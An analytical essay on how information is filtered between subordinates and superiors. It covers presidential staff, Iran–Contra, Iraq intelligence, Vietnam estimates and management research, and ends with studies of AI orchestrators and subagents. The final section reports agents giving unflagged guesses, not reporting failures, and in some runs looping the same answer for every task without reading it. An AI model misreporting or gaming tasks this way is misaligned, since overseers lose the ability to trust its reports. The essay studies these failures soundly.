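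John Sununu, Bush's first chief of staff, had strong policy views of his own. According to press reports that Pfiffner cites, senior officials were so frustrated at being cut off that Bush opened a post office box at his summer home in Maine, where they could write to him directly. Louis Sullivan, the health secretary, confirmed on television that he had used it, though he said it was only for political advice. Pfiffner regards the box as an admission that the organization had failed, but it also shows that Bush had noticed the filter and found a way around it. Bush knew his cabinet well and telephoned people constantly, and Pfiffner does not think he was ever isolated.

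The four cases support the argument unevenly. Adams lost his job because he had accepted gifts from a businessman and called regulators on the man's behalf. Sununu's troubles included dozens of trips on military aircraft. Both had been so rude to so many people that few defended them. Those are good reasons to avoid a domineering chief, but they are little evidence of what the president knew. Resignation is also a weak measure of failure, because chiefs of staff since 1969 have lasted only about two years on average, and Haldeman lasted four.

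### Can a chief manage the president?

Chiefs of staff look powerful to their colleagues. Villalobos, Vaughn and Cohen (2014), in *Public Management in Political Institutions*, surveyed officials from the Reagan, Bush and Clinton administrations, and 198 of the 776 they wrote to replied. Respondents rated the influence of each chief they had worked with from 1 to 7. The predicted chance that they would see the chief as influential was about 16 percentage points higher in the most hierarchical White House than in the least hierarchical, and almost 7 points lower under the most accessible president than under the least accessible. This fits the idea that a gatekeeper matters less when people can reach the president in other ways. But the same people rated both the chief's influence and the conditions that might explain it, and the researchers stress that they measured perceptions.

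However, *Do White House Chiefs of Staff “manage up”?* found little evidence that chiefs changed the length of the president's day, how tightly it was packed or what kinds of activity filled it. Any of these could have changed if a chief had taken tasks off the president's hands, made his day more efficient or steered him toward different work. The study used records of presidents' daily work from John F. Kennedy to George W. Bush, covering nine presidencies and 21 chiefs.

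The two results are compatible. A chief of staff who cannot change how the president works may still decide which version of a dispute the president reads. Counting hours of briefings can't show what the briefers left out. That requires comparing what the staff knew with what they told the president, and such records usually become public only after something has gone badly wrong.

### Iran–Contra: keeping a decision from the president

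In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly took part in arms sales to Iran, hoping to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon and to open relations with Tehran. Officials used some of the proceeds to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, although Congress had banned or restricted such aid at the time. The National Security Council staff, whose job is to coordinate policy, ran the operation. Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North made most of the working decisions and reported to the national security adviser, who from December 1985 was Vice Admiral John Poindexter.

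Reagan knew about the arms sales and went ahead with them even though his secretaries of state and defense, George Shultz and Caspar Weinberger, had told him in person that they were opposed. The Tower Commission (1987), which Reagan appointed to investigate, thought it plausible that he had approved even the 1985 shipments in advance. But it found no evidence that he knew about the diversion of money to the Contras before his attorney general told him in November 1986.

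Poindexter told Congress in July 1987 that he had made "a very deliberate decision not to ask the President" so that Reagan could deny knowledge if the story leaked, according to the transcript that Brown University reproduces. He was sure that Reagan would have approved, and said he would very likely have told Reagan if Reagan had asked. When the committee's counsel asked whether he had considered that the president ought to have the choice, Poindexter replied, "That thought didn't cross my mind at the time."

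Poindexter withheld information deliberately, but his motive differed from the one in Aghion and Tirole's model, where a subordinate keeps quiet so that his superior won't choose a different project. Poindexter said he expected no disagreement, though it is easy to be certain of a superior's agreement without asking. His silence gave the president deniability, which was useful only because Congress and the press might hold the president to account. By his account, he was serving the president by keeping him uninformed. Punishing disloyalty would not deter a subordinate who believes he is being loyal.

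Poindexter's account has problems. North claimed to have sent five memos upward seeking approval, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Iran-Contra Hearings*, the chairman of the Senate committee, Daniel Inouye, openly doubted that Poindexter would have kept such a plan from his boss. Poindexter had also told a different story earlier. Regan told the Tower Commission that on November 24, 1986, he asked Poindexter what he had known about the diversion. Poindexter replied that he'd had a feeling something bad was going on, but "I really didn't want to know." That reply is hard to reconcile with his later claim that he had made a very deliberate decision.

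Poindexter faced different incentives before Congress and at his trial. Congress had given him immunity, so prosecutors could not use his testimony against him. The Independent Counsel's *United States v. John M. Poindexter* recounts that when he went on trial in 1990, his lawyers argued that Reagan had approved his actions. The jury convicted him of five felonies, including obstructing Congress and making false statements to it, but an appeals court overturned the convictions because of the immunized testimony. The Independent Counsel, Lawrence Walsh, concluded that he could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Reagan had known the criminal facts, which does not establish that Reagan was unaware of them.

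The methods of secrecy are better documented than the motives. Poindexter, a computer expert, set up a private channel called "Private Blank Check" on the council's message system so that he and North could write to each other without colleagues screening the messages. In May 1986 he told North to discuss his operational role with nobody else, not even CIA director William Casey. When the affair began to come out, Poindexter deleted 5,012 messages and North deleted 736. They overlooked the backup tapes, which the White House kept for two weeks in case of accidental loss. Investigators used the tapes to recover everything that was in the two men's files in mid-November. If Poindexter and North are compared to AI subagents, their reports to the overseer were false or missing, but a record of their messages survived because they did not control every copy.

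Some of the documents and interviews can also be checked against each other. Manucher Ghorbanifar, an Iranian middleman, told the Tower Commission that North had asked whether Iran would pay $10,000 for each missile instead of $6,500. On 1,000 missiles, the difference is $3.5 million. That is consistent with North's statement to the attorney general that $3 million to $4 million went to the Contras after the February 1986 shipment, although neither man is an ideal witness.

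The president didn't know what his staff were doing, and secrecy also kept the staff from learning things that other parts of his government had known for years. The CIA had decided in 1980 that Ghorbanifar was neither reliable nor trustworthy. When an Israeli official proposed using an Iranian intermediary in July 1985, Robert McFarlane, then the national security adviser, apparently didn't know that the man was Ghorbanifar or what the CIA had concluded about him. Later, because so few people in the departments knew of the operation, North had little access to their expertise and relied on private dealers with money at stake.

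The Tower Commission spread the blame widely. It faulted the council's staff for taking operational control, and found that nobody had reviewed the operation rigorously or kept adequate records of what the president had decided. It wrote that the procedures for policy review "did not fail" but were largely ignored. It also said that Regan, as much as anyone, should have insisted on an orderly process, because he had asserted more personal control over the White House staff than almost any recent chief and had attended nearly all the relevant meetings. Regan controlled access to the president, but the trouble developed among people who already had that access. There is no sign that he ran the operation, and the Independent Counsel noted that he was not in a position to authorize it.

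Some of the officials around Reagan did not want to know more. Shultz asked to hear only what he needed to do his job. In the commission's view, he and Weinberger protected the record of their own objections and then distanced themselves. By Regan's account, Poindexter had avoided looking into the diversion. In a series of meetings in November 1986, Poindexter gave senior officials a false history of the arms sales. Most of them, including Reagan, had reason to believe it was wrong, but the surviving notes do not show anyone correcting him. Giving these officials more context would not have done much to fix that.

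The commission, which Reagan had appointed, criticized him carefully. He had left policy review and execution to his advisers. The commission said that in such a risky operation he should have made sure the system did not fail him, and that "at no time did he insist upon accountability and performance review". The congressional committees were harsher. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Puts Ultimate Iran Blame on Reagan*, they found that he had failed to supervise his subordinates and bore ultimate responsibility. Poindexter said he would probably have answered if asked, so a single question might have exposed the diversion, but Reagan would have needed some reason to ask it.

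### Iraq's weapons: how doubts dropped out of the daily brief

The errors about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion show how badly a president can be misinformed even when nobody is trying to deceive him. In 2005, a commission led by Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, reported on why the intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their judgments about Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

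The best-known document is the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which set out the agencies' joint view in about 90 pages. It was badly wrong, but it recorded some disagreement. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Experts at the Department of Energy correctly doubted that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium. The tubes were for conventional rockets.

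Bush had also been reading the President's Daily Brief, short articles that the CIA prepared for him each morning. Silberman and Robb's commission judged these articles "more alarmist and less nuanced" than the estimate, though the underlying intelligence was not markedly different. Their attention-grabbing headlines and repeated coverage of the same subjects gave the impression of many confirming reports when there were few sources. The agencies sometimes told senior officials about evidence of a weapons programme but not about later information that cast doubt on it.

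Repeated reports from one source can make a reader far too confident. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source's word multiplies the odds that it is true by four. The reader should now be 80% confident. Five articles that all go back to that source should leave him at 80%, but if he takes them for five independent reports, he multiplies the odds by four each time, reaches 1,024 to 1 and becomes 99.9% sure. This can happen even if every article accurately summarizes what the source said, if the articles don't mention that they all rely on the same man.

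The case of the mobile biological laboratories was close to that. Almost everything the agencies believed about them came from an Iraqi exile in Germany, code-named Curveball, who turned out to have made up his story. American military intelligence circulated nearly 100 reports based on his claims, although German intelligence controlled access to him. Some CIA officers came to doubt him before the war. A division chief said he had passed the doubts up, but the agency's director, George Tenet, and his deputy, John McLaughlin, said they did not remember hearing them. Either way, the doubts did not reach the people relying on his story.

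The commission found no evidence that political pressure had made analysts change their judgments, although it acknowledged that the climate did not encourage scepticism. It had no mandate to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, which limits what it can say about the White House. It also thought the daily articles seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep their most important reader interested. So lack of space was not the only reason doubts were lost. Writers who compete for a busy reader's attention learn that a firm headline does better than a qualified one, and they leave out doubts without meaning to hide them.

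The doubts were available in the long estimate, but a senior official told reporters in July 2003 that he did not think Bush had read every word of it. Few presidents would have read it all. A dissent on page 84 can be on the record and still not affect the decision.

### Vietnam: an argument over whom to count

In 1967 American officials argued about how many enemies they were fighting in South Vietnam. The military command there, under General William Westmoreland, put the number at just under 300,000 in its official count, the order of battle. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, had found captured documents suggesting that there were far more guerrillas and village militia members than the official count showed. By the middle of the year the agency's analysts favoured a total of about 500,000.

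The gap was awkward because the administration was telling the public that the war was going well. In August, Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, cabled Washington to recommend leaving the part-time village militias out of the total. He argued that they were not a serious fighting force. He also wrote that the command had been "projecting an image of success", and that the press would draw a gloomy and mistaken conclusion from a higher number, whatever explanation the command gave.

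The CIA gave way at a conference in Saigon in September. The resulting estimate, which CIA director Richard Helms sent to President Lyndon Johnson in November, put enemy military strength at 223,000 to 248,000. It listed 75,000 to 85,000 political organizers separately and discussed the militias in the text without giving a current total. Even with the organizers added back, the total comes to roughly 300,000 to 330,000. A reader who looked only at the military total would have seen a figure well below the old count of almost 300,000, although the new evidence suggested that enemy strength was higher than that count. About eleven weeks after Helms sent the estimate, communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive.

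In this case, pressure shaped the figure during the argument over definitions, before the estimate went to Johnson. An honest staff secretary could have delivered the estimate untouched, and Johnson would still have received a filtered figure. Only someone who knew the figure's history could have seen the filtering.

Historians still disagree about how to judge Westmoreland's command. The case against it relies on the Abrams cable and on officers such as General Joseph McChristian, Westmoreland's former intelligence chief. McChristian testified that when he brought Westmoreland a cable with higher figures in May 1967, Westmoreland called it a political bombshell and kept it. Westmoreland denied suppressing anything. He said that farmers, women and old men with few weapons did not belong in a count of fighting forces, and that he was entitled to question the new numbers. Critics reply that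 the militias planted many of the mines and booby traps that killed American soldiers.

In 1982 a CBS documentary accused the command of a conspiracy to deceive, and Westmoreland sued. He dropped the case in February 1985, shortly before it would have gone to the jury. Harold Ford, a former CIA officer, largely describes the episode as a surrender by the agency in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* (1998). But the agencies could have reached a bad compromise without plotting against the president. Helms warned Johnson in his covering memo that the new figures were sensitive and differed from earlier ones, so Johnson knew at least that there was a controversy. Whether a higher count would have made Tet less of a surprise is also disputed, since knowing the number of militia members would not have revealed when or where the main forces would strike.

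### Two recent accounts that remain disputed

In *Fear* (2018), the journalist Bob Woodward reported that Gary Cohn, Donald Trump's chief economic adviser, took a draft letter from the president's desk in 2017 so that Trump would not sign it. The letter would have ended a trade agreement with South Korea. Woodward wrote that Rob Porter, the staff secretary, also worked to stop such papers. Trump said nobody had taken anything from him. Cohn said the book did not accurately portray his experience, but gave no details. Porter said people who spoke of stolen papers misunderstood how the White House reviews documents. Woodward printed the letter, which shows that a draft existed but not who removed it or why.

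Porter's answer is partly persuasive, because a staff secretary's job includes holding back papers that the right people have not reviewed. Haldeman sometimes delayed carrying out orders that Nixon gave in anger, and Pfiffner doesn't fault him for it. But a president needs to know that the paper exists and be able to ask for it back, and on Woodward's account, the aides were counting on Trump to forget.

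*Original Sin*, a 2025 book by Jake Tapper and Alex Thompson, reported that as Joe Biden aged, a small group of aides and relatives limited who saw him and shielded him from discouraging polls. Biden said in June 2025 that he had made the decisions during his presidency and that any claim to the contrary was "ridiculous and false". Republicans on a House committee later accused his aides of concealing his decline, and the committee's Democrats disputed their findings. A president can make every decision himself and still get filtered information, so Biden's statement doesn't settle what reached him. The book's interviews, many of them with unnamed people, don't settle it either. Comparing the papers his staff held with the papers they gave him would be better evidence.

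### The cases nobody investigates

Commissions investigate disasters, so their cases can show how information gets lost but not how often. Suppose a White House holds back 2,000 papers a year and five turn out to matter. A historian who studies only those five will find a failure every time, although the staff were right about 99.75% of the papers. Failures can also be undercounted, because some papers that would have changed a decision never come to light. The Tower Commission made some attempt to look further by examining twelve crises going back to Harry Truman. It concluded that the National Security Council system was basically sound and had sometimes worked "with real brilliance". But because this sample also consisted of crises, it can't show how often the system failed overall.

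Most of these presidents wanted a filter. Eisenhower praised Adams for keeping unnecessary detail away from him. One insider told Cohen and Walcott's project that Haldeman kept people out because he was "implementing Nixon's instructions faithfully, maybe harshly". Ford, who had tried working without a filter, said that a president needs someone he trusts completely to act as one. Trump, by contrast, preferred an open door in his first term. More than a dozen aides could walk in early on, and he resisted when his second chief of staff, John Kelly, tried to regulate access.

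A president who asks his staff to spare him the details has not necessarily agreed to everything they leave out. Reagan chose to delegate, and he may well have been happy not to hear how the missiles got to Iran. That doesn't mean he also chose not to hear where the money from the sale went. The staff who knew about the money made that decision for him.

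## How much do human hierarchies distort reports, and how much of it is deliberate?

Researchers have studied distortion in everyday work, not only after disasters, by simulating it in a laboratory, questioning bosses and subordinates separately, or finding an archive that holds both the papers sent to superiors and those that weren't. They measured different things, so their results can't be combined into one figure for how much a hierarchy distorts reports.

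The cause of a distortion is harder to establish than its size. Suppose a plant manager's monthly report doesn't mention that a new machine keeps breaking down. He may have had only one page and put other matters first, which is compression. He may have chosen the machine himself and be protecting his chance of promotion. He may be protecting the plant's budget from head office, out of loyalty to his organization. Or he may believe that the chief executive is proud of the machine, and be guessing at what his superior wants to hear. The report would be the same in each case, but giving him a second page would help only if the cause was compression.

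### Ambition and trust

William Read's *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962) is the usual starting point. Read studied 52 pairs of managers, each a superior and his subordinate, in three large companies. He asked both how difficult the subordinate's various work problems were and took disagreement as a sign that the subordinate had not communicated them accurately. The more the subordinate wanted promotion, the less the two agreed. The subordinate's trust in his superior weakened this link but did not remove it.

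The pattern fits self-protection, since an ambitious manager has more to lose by admitting that he is struggling. But the study is correlational, and Read measured differences in belief without seeing any messages. Those differences could have come from distorted reports, from a superior who didn't listen, or from one who heard everything and thought the problem was easy. Ambitious managers may also take on unusual work that their bosses understand less well.

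Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts addressed part of this in three laboratory experiments, described in *Information Filtration in Organizations* (1974). Participants played members of an organization and decided which information to pass on. The experimenters varied whether the receiver was the sender's superior, subordinate or peer, and how much reason the sender had to trust the receiver. When the message went up, senders were more likely to pass on items that made them look good, and they passed on more when they trusted the person above them. Because the experimenters set the direction and the trust, they could say that these caused the difference. They also knew exactly what information each sender had, which Read did not.

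O'Reilly's *The Intentional Distortion of Information in Organizational Communication* (1978) combined laboratory work with field surveys. In the laboratory, people who distrusted the receiver suppressed more information, especially when it reflected badly on them, even if it was important for the receiver's decision. This is the clearest evidence that self-protection causes omissions, because participants had the items in front of them and chose what to leave out, so forgetting and ignorance can't explain the result.

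The role-play experiment doesn't show how large the effect is at work. Participants don't depend on the boss for their income and will never meet him again, which could make them either more careless or more honest than real managers. In the field surveys, employees who trusted their superiors less also reported more distortion. But the same people described both their trust and their own conduct, and someone who hides things from his boss may come to trust him less as a result. The surveys are therefore consistent with the experiments, but they don't confirm whether low trust causes distortion or distortion lowers trust.

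### Complaints that stayed in the prefecture

In December 2014, someone leaked the emails of the Communist Party's propaganda department in one prefecture, a level of government between the province and the county, in south-central China. Part of the department's job was to monitor the internet for citizens' complaints and report them to the province. In *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) noticed that some of its monitoring reports had gone to provincial officials while others had circulated only inside the prefecture, so they could compare what the department recorded with what it sent up.

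Between January and November 2014, the department recorded 1,412 distinct complaints and sent 590 of them to the province. The share it sent depended on whom the complaints accused.

| Whom the complaint accused of wrongdoing | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
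| Other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| No one (pollution, schools, taxis and so on) | about 1,011 | about 434 | about 43% |

The last row follows by subtraction. A county counted as tied if at least two of the prefecture's 14 top party leaders came from it or had worked there. Six of the twelve counties met this definition.

The complaints that the department passed on to the province were often similar to those it did not. It told the province that a former party secretary in one county had allegedly sold reservoir land illegally, and that people accused a police chief there of torturing suspects. It did not pass on two complaints from another county. In one, citizens said the health insurance bureau had made them pay for two extra years and never credited the money. In the other, they said about ten city management officers had beaten people outside a building where officials were holding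 a provincial conference on petitions and social stability.

Pan and Chen tested several innocent explanations. The department might have sent up the most common subjects, the complaints that affected the most people, first-hand accounts, or matters that only the province could settle. After controlling for these, they found that the department was still about 21 percentage points less likely to send up a complaint that accused the prefecture government than one that did not. The result for tied counties is less certain, because with the same controls, chance alone would produce a difference that large nearly one time in ten.

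The officials misled the province mainly by leaving things out. The information they sent was real, and much of it made someone look bad. Most of the evidence also stayed public, because 84% of the complaints were on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor. Provincial officials could have searched for these complaints, but they apparently relied on the department to read them. On websites the prefecture ran, complaints about its own wrongdoing were more likely to disappear.

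Compression is unlikely to explain this, since a writer who is merely short of space has no reason to drop complaints according to whom they accuse. Self-interest and loyalty are harder to tell apart. The propaganda officials were mostly protecting the prefecture's leaders, not hiding their own misconduct. The leaders controlled their promotions, while the provincial propaganda department the officials reported to did not. So the officials may have protected themselves by protecting their bosses, or they may have felt loyal to the prefecture. The county figures favour personal ties over loyalty to the prefecture as a whole, because counties without those ties belong to it too and got no such protection, but this is the weaker of the two findings.

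Pan and Chen studied one prefecture through an archive of unknown origin, and they had no record of phone calls or meetings. They could not check whether the accusations were true, so a department might have been doing its job well by holding back only false ones. But in that case, citizens must have invented many more accusations about the prefecture than about untied counties. The prefecture was not an obvious outlier. It was about average in wealth, and 45 of the 54 other prefectures they sampled had leaders at a similar stage in their careers relative to the provincial leaders above them.

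### Do advisers speak for their departments?

Political scientists describe loyalty to an organization with the proverb "where you stand depends on where you sit", which Graham Allison made famous in his work on the Cuban missile crisis. On this view, a secretary of state recommends diplomacy because that is what his department does, and a secretary of defense recommends force for the same reason. A president who knew this would treat their advice in somewhat the same way as the agency head in the budget model treats her subordinate's figure.

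In *Informing the Leader*, Schub (2022) tested the idea on American crises of the Cold War. He collected 5,404 statements that 176 people made to presidents from Eisenhower to Carter, in meetings or memos, during 61 crises in which the president considered using force. He then compared the positions of the State and Defense departments' civilian leaders in each crisis. Defense was more aggressive in 18 and State in 15, with no real difference in the other 28. Individuals also switched sides. In 1969 Secretary of State William Rogers opposed bombing Cambodia, while Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird approved. Three years later Laird opposed using B-52 bombers against industrial areas in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers consented.

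An adviser's department did predict what he talked about. Schub labelled 475 passages by hand as mainly about an enemy's military strength or its politics, such as how united it was and how much it would endure, then trained a program to classify the rest. State Department officials talked more about politics. They also used more words that express uncertainty, such as "possibility" and "approximately". These made up 5.6% of their text against 5.0% for everyone else, a difference of six words per thousand that a president would hardly have noticed. The gap was larger when each department spoke about its own area of expertise, politics for State and military matters for Defense.

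Before the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, for instance, defense officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilize the island. Thomas Mann of the State Department told President Johnson that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were "still uncertain". Both statements could be honest and correct, but a president who heard only the first would have been confident about how many divisions he needed and unaware of the more important question of where those troops' loyalties lay.

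Schub attributes this to a division of labour, in which advisers learn about what their departments study and presidents discourage them from straying. Barack Obama, for example, reportedly criticized his secretary of state, John Kerry, for bringing him military plans for Syria. This is closer to compression than to loyalty, because each adviser reduces a crisis to the part his department understands. Hearing from several departments can fill in what any one leaves out, even if all of them are honest.

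The evidence against departmental loyalty is narrower than it may look. A department can protect itself without arguing for or against force, for example by playing down its failures or defending an old estimate. Schub's measure of aggressiveness would miss this kind of behavior, including the dispute over how many enemies to count in Vietnam. He also studied crises, when presidents pay attention and can dismiss advisers who mislead them, and he expects that departmental interests may matter more in calmer times or lower in the hierarchy. His study is observational and mostly records what advisers said, so it can't show everything they withheld. Schub did check officials' communications below the president's level for signs that the military was hiding its doubts from the president, and found none.

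### When the people below don't know either

All of this assumes that subordinates have accurate information to distort. The usual argument for delegation is that they know more than their superiors, and Rogger and Somani (2018) tested this in Ethiopia in *Hierarchy and Information*. In 2016 they interviewed 1,831 officials in 382 federal, regional and district organizations working on agriculture, education, health, revenue or trade. They asked for basic facts about particular districts, such as the population or the number of children in primary school, without letting anyone look up the answers, and compared the replies with the census and official statistics.

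About half of the officials gave a district population that was at least 50% too high or too low, and only 22% came within 20% of the census figure. On questions in an official's own field, such as school enrolment for education officials, 62% were off by at least 50%. In 23% of cases the answer was "don't know". The journal version, Rogger and Somani (2023), reports that just over half of officials had errors of at least 50% across all the questions.

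Federal and regional officials also tried to rank three districts by population. Federal officials answered about the region they said they knew best. Only 18% got the order right, and random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

As the case for delegation predicts, district officials made smaller errors than federal and regional officials answering about the same districts, by about a third of a standard deviation, and they said "don't know" less often. The advantage was modest, and the groups overlapped a good deal. Within a single office, junior staff knew no more than their managers. In the district organizations that monitored their own performance least, officials knew no more than their colleagues at the centre.

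Rogger and Somani explain this with Aghion and Tirole's theory. A district office in Ethiopia makes many day-to-day decisions that the centre can't overrule, so its officials have a reason to learn about the district. A junior employee whose manager can overrule him has less reason to learn, and he can leave it to her. Physical distance from the district explained little. The researchers also sent a random group of officials a briefing with the correct figures, which cut errors by about a quarter of a standard deviation. All of the improvement came from organizations with below-average management, which suggests that better-run ones had already given their staff a reason to find out.

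Unlike the briefing result, the comparison between levels does not come from an experiment, and districts differ from ministries in many ways besides who can overrule whom. The test could also be biased in either direction. District offices help to process some of the official statistics, which would make it easier for their staff to give the official number. But a district officer who has watched a town grow may have a more accurate figure than an old census, and the test would count his answer as a mistake. An official who is wrong about population or enrolment may also know other useful things about the district, such as which headteacher never turns up.

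*Don't Know, Don't Care* (Agness, Dupas and colleagues, 2026) found that local officials in Ethiopia knew little about what citizens wanted from public services and often had different priorities from them. In three experiments, the researchers offered or gave officials information about local conditions and preferences. The officials showed little demand for it, and those who received it neither revised their beliefs nor changed their policies. Officials who don't want such information will not pass it on to their superiors, however much their superiors trust them.

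An overseer therefore has to check that a context gap exists before worrying about what the report omits. If a district officer has never counted the schoolchildren, he can only respond to a request for a fuller or franker report with a longer guess. The same is true of a subagent that was asked to read a contract but never opened the file.

### How much of it is deliberate?

People also lose information when they have nothing to gain by it. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed this in *Remembering* (1932) by having people reproduce a story from memory, each working from the previous person's version. They had no boss to please, but the stories still became shorter and more conventional, and unfamiliar details dropped out or turned into familiar ones. In *Communication and its constraints on the structure of organisations*, Laing (1980) devised a way to code and classify messages, then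 applied Bartlett's method to management by passing spoken information through a series of people.

None of the field studies here separates guessing what a superior wants to hear from other motives. Ambitious managers in Read's companies may have been guessing, and so may the Chinese officials, who were more likely to send up complaints with a positive tone, but either group could equally have been protecting itself. The best evidence on guessing comes from an experiment that Claire Zimmerman and Raymond Bauer published in 1956. They told students they would be speaking either to a group that wanted better conditions for teachers or to one that wanted to save taxpayers' money, then gave them arguments about teachers' pay. A week later the students remembered more of the arguments that their expected audience would like.

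If that result holds for officials, they filter some evidence without deciding to. A subordinate who has forgotten the unwelcome evidence can write a report that is truthful as far as he knows, so a test of his honesty would not reveal the omission. But the experiment is flawed because the students believed their speeches would enter a competition, which gave them an obvious reason to concentrate on the arguments that would help them win.

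The Chinese archive allows a rough estimate of how much omission was deliberate in one office. The department kept back 822 of its 1,412 complaints. If it had sent up accusations against the prefecture government and the tied counties at the same 50% rate as accusations against other counties, about 45 more complaints would have reached the province, roughly 5% of those it kept back.

This is only a rough minimum for deliberate concealment. It relies partly on the weak result for tied counties, and it treats every other omission as innocent. That is probably too generous, because the department also preferred cheerful complaints and usually held back those that affected more than one household. Even so, most of what the province never saw may have been left out through the ordinary selection that any office has to make. The deliberate omissions did damage because they were concentrated on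 accusations against the prefecture government. If the department had picked its 590 complaints at random, the province would have received about 33 such accusations instead of 17.

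## What is lost between AI subagents and the agent that manages them?

Pan and Chen needed a leaked archive to compare what officials knew with what they reported to their superiors. The comparison is easy with AI agents because researchers can read the agents' traces. They can also give the same job to one agent with no subordinates to see what is lost in the hand-off itself.

### One searcher or several

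*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested delegation on web searches that should suit it well, because each question asked for several unrelated facts. The four sets of questions asked for the release years of five books, the ages at which Nobel laureates won their prizes, the GDP growth of four countries in a given year, and the launch years of four products that had won a design award. Every set included older facts, which the models might remember from training, and facts from 2025 or 2026, which they could not.

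The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the smaller Qwen3-30B, in four set-ups. In the first, the model had no tools and answered from memory. In the second, it worked as a single agent and searched the web itself. Under forced delegation, an orchestrator had to split the question and hand every part to a subagent that could search. Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could answer a part itself if it thought it knew the answer. Orchestrators could not search and received only the subagents' final answers. An orchestrator and its subagents always ran on the same model, so they differed in context, not ability.

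The table gives the average share of items that the four models got right.

| Set-up | Older facts | Newer facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Before rounding, delegation lowered scores by 1 to 3 points on older facts and 9 to 11 on newer ones. There are 32 comparisons if each model is counted separately on each set of older or newer questions. Forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 of them and better in 10, and optional delegation did worse in 22 and better in 7. The delegated systems had a larger search allowance. For five books, a single agent could make 10 searches and open 15 pages, while an orchestrator could call subagents 10 times, with 2 searches and 3 pages per call, for a total of 20 searches and 30 pages.

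The loss varied widely between models. On the newer questions about books, GDP and Nobel prizes, forced delegation lowered GPT-5's accuracy by about 29 points and that of the other three models by about 4. GPT-5 got 89% of the newer GDP figures right when it worked alone and 35% when it had to delegate. Claude scored 5 points higher on the same GDP questions when it had to delegate. Much of the average loss therefore comes from GPT-5, which was also the most accurate model when working alone.

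Some of the samples are small, with only 20 questions on newer books and 12 on newer Nobel prizes. All four models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to how much the best current systems lose. The traces are more useful because they show where the information was lost.

### How a novel became a song

*The Night We Met* is a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. When GPT-5 had to find the novel's release year, it asked a subagent when the Lord Huron song of the same name was released. The subagent correctly answered 2015. An overseer who checked the subagent's trace would have found a competent search, because the mistake was in GPT-5's request.

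The user's request listed titles and asked for their release years without mentioning books. The orchestrator saw five titles together, which was a fair hint that they were books. The subagent saw only one title and whatever the orchestrator had added. These additions were usually right for older books. When GPT-5 was forced to delegate and specified the type of work, such as a novel or a film, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for newer ones. Every author's name that an orchestrator added for a newer book was wrong.

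Single agents also guess. When GPT-5 did the search itself and included the kind of work in its first query, it got the kind right for 63% of the newer books. But a single agent can tell which details it made up and sees the search results that contradict them, while a subagent can't tell the orchestrator's guess from something the user said.

GPT-5 also told a subagent that *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, was a film or short film. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator gave the user that year as its answer without saying it was a guess. This is an unusually simple example of what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption.

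The researchers' instructions may have encouraged some of this. They told orchestrators, but not the single agent, to make each part of the question self-contained, which can lead orchestrators to fill in details.

Details can also gradually be lost over a long chain of hand-offs, much as Oliver Williamson thought a chief's intentions were. In *Harness as a Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran agents through a simulated year at university with 1,284 consecutive tasks. Some exam questions depended on invented rules from lectures hundreds of tasks earlier, so an agent had to look them up. Whenever an agent's context filled up, it handed the rest of the year to a new subagent, which later did the same.

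In one version of the system, the researchers told each agent to copy its instructions word for word into the next agent's brief. In the run they describe, the first agent dropped most of the advice on keeping a searchable record. The seventeenth agent's brief had no instruction to keep a record, and the agents stopped keeping one. The thirty-first agent's brief still contained notes on a task finished 270 tasks earlier. That agent used ordinary mathematics to answer an exam question, without looking up the invented rules, and got it wrong. In four other runs, an agent wrote a loop that submitted the same letter for every remaining task without reading the question.

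In another version, the agent passed on the original instructions and the entire history as stored objects that the next agent could search, so no agent had to retype them. The sixty-sixth agent in one such chain searched the history, found the right lecture and answered the same exam question correctly. On tasks that needed information from more than 50 tasks earlier, the pass rate was 72.5%, compared with 38.5% with copying. These tests used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and a stronger one might copy more carefully. Storing the material doesn't depend on careful copying, since no agent has to decide which sentences to keep.

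An orchestrator may also give bad orders because it lacks information that its subagent has. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) describes a customer-service test in which an orchestrator talked to a simulated customer and told a database agent what to change. Only the database agent had the descriptions of the database tools. It carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a version that corrected this but did not rerun the full experiment with it.

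### Failures that stayed in the trace

Many websites block automated programs. A single agent that was blocked still got about 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% when delegation was forced and 52% when it was optional.

When a website refuses a visit, a single agent sees the refusal and can try another site. A subagent sees it too, but the orchestrator, which decides what to do next, gets only the subagent's final answer. On one GDP question, an orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, which refused the visit. The subagent didn't mention the refusal, which was recorded only in traces that no agent read. The orchestrator kept sending requests that met the same refusal, each to a new subagent that didn't know the site was blocked.

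The study behind these percentages didn't block pages at random, so the affected items may have been harder or may have been handled more often by models that delegate badly. Sites refused 13% of page visits by single agents and 17% to 20% under delegation. Stojanovska and colleagues suggest only that the hidden failures may have contributed to the lower accuracy.

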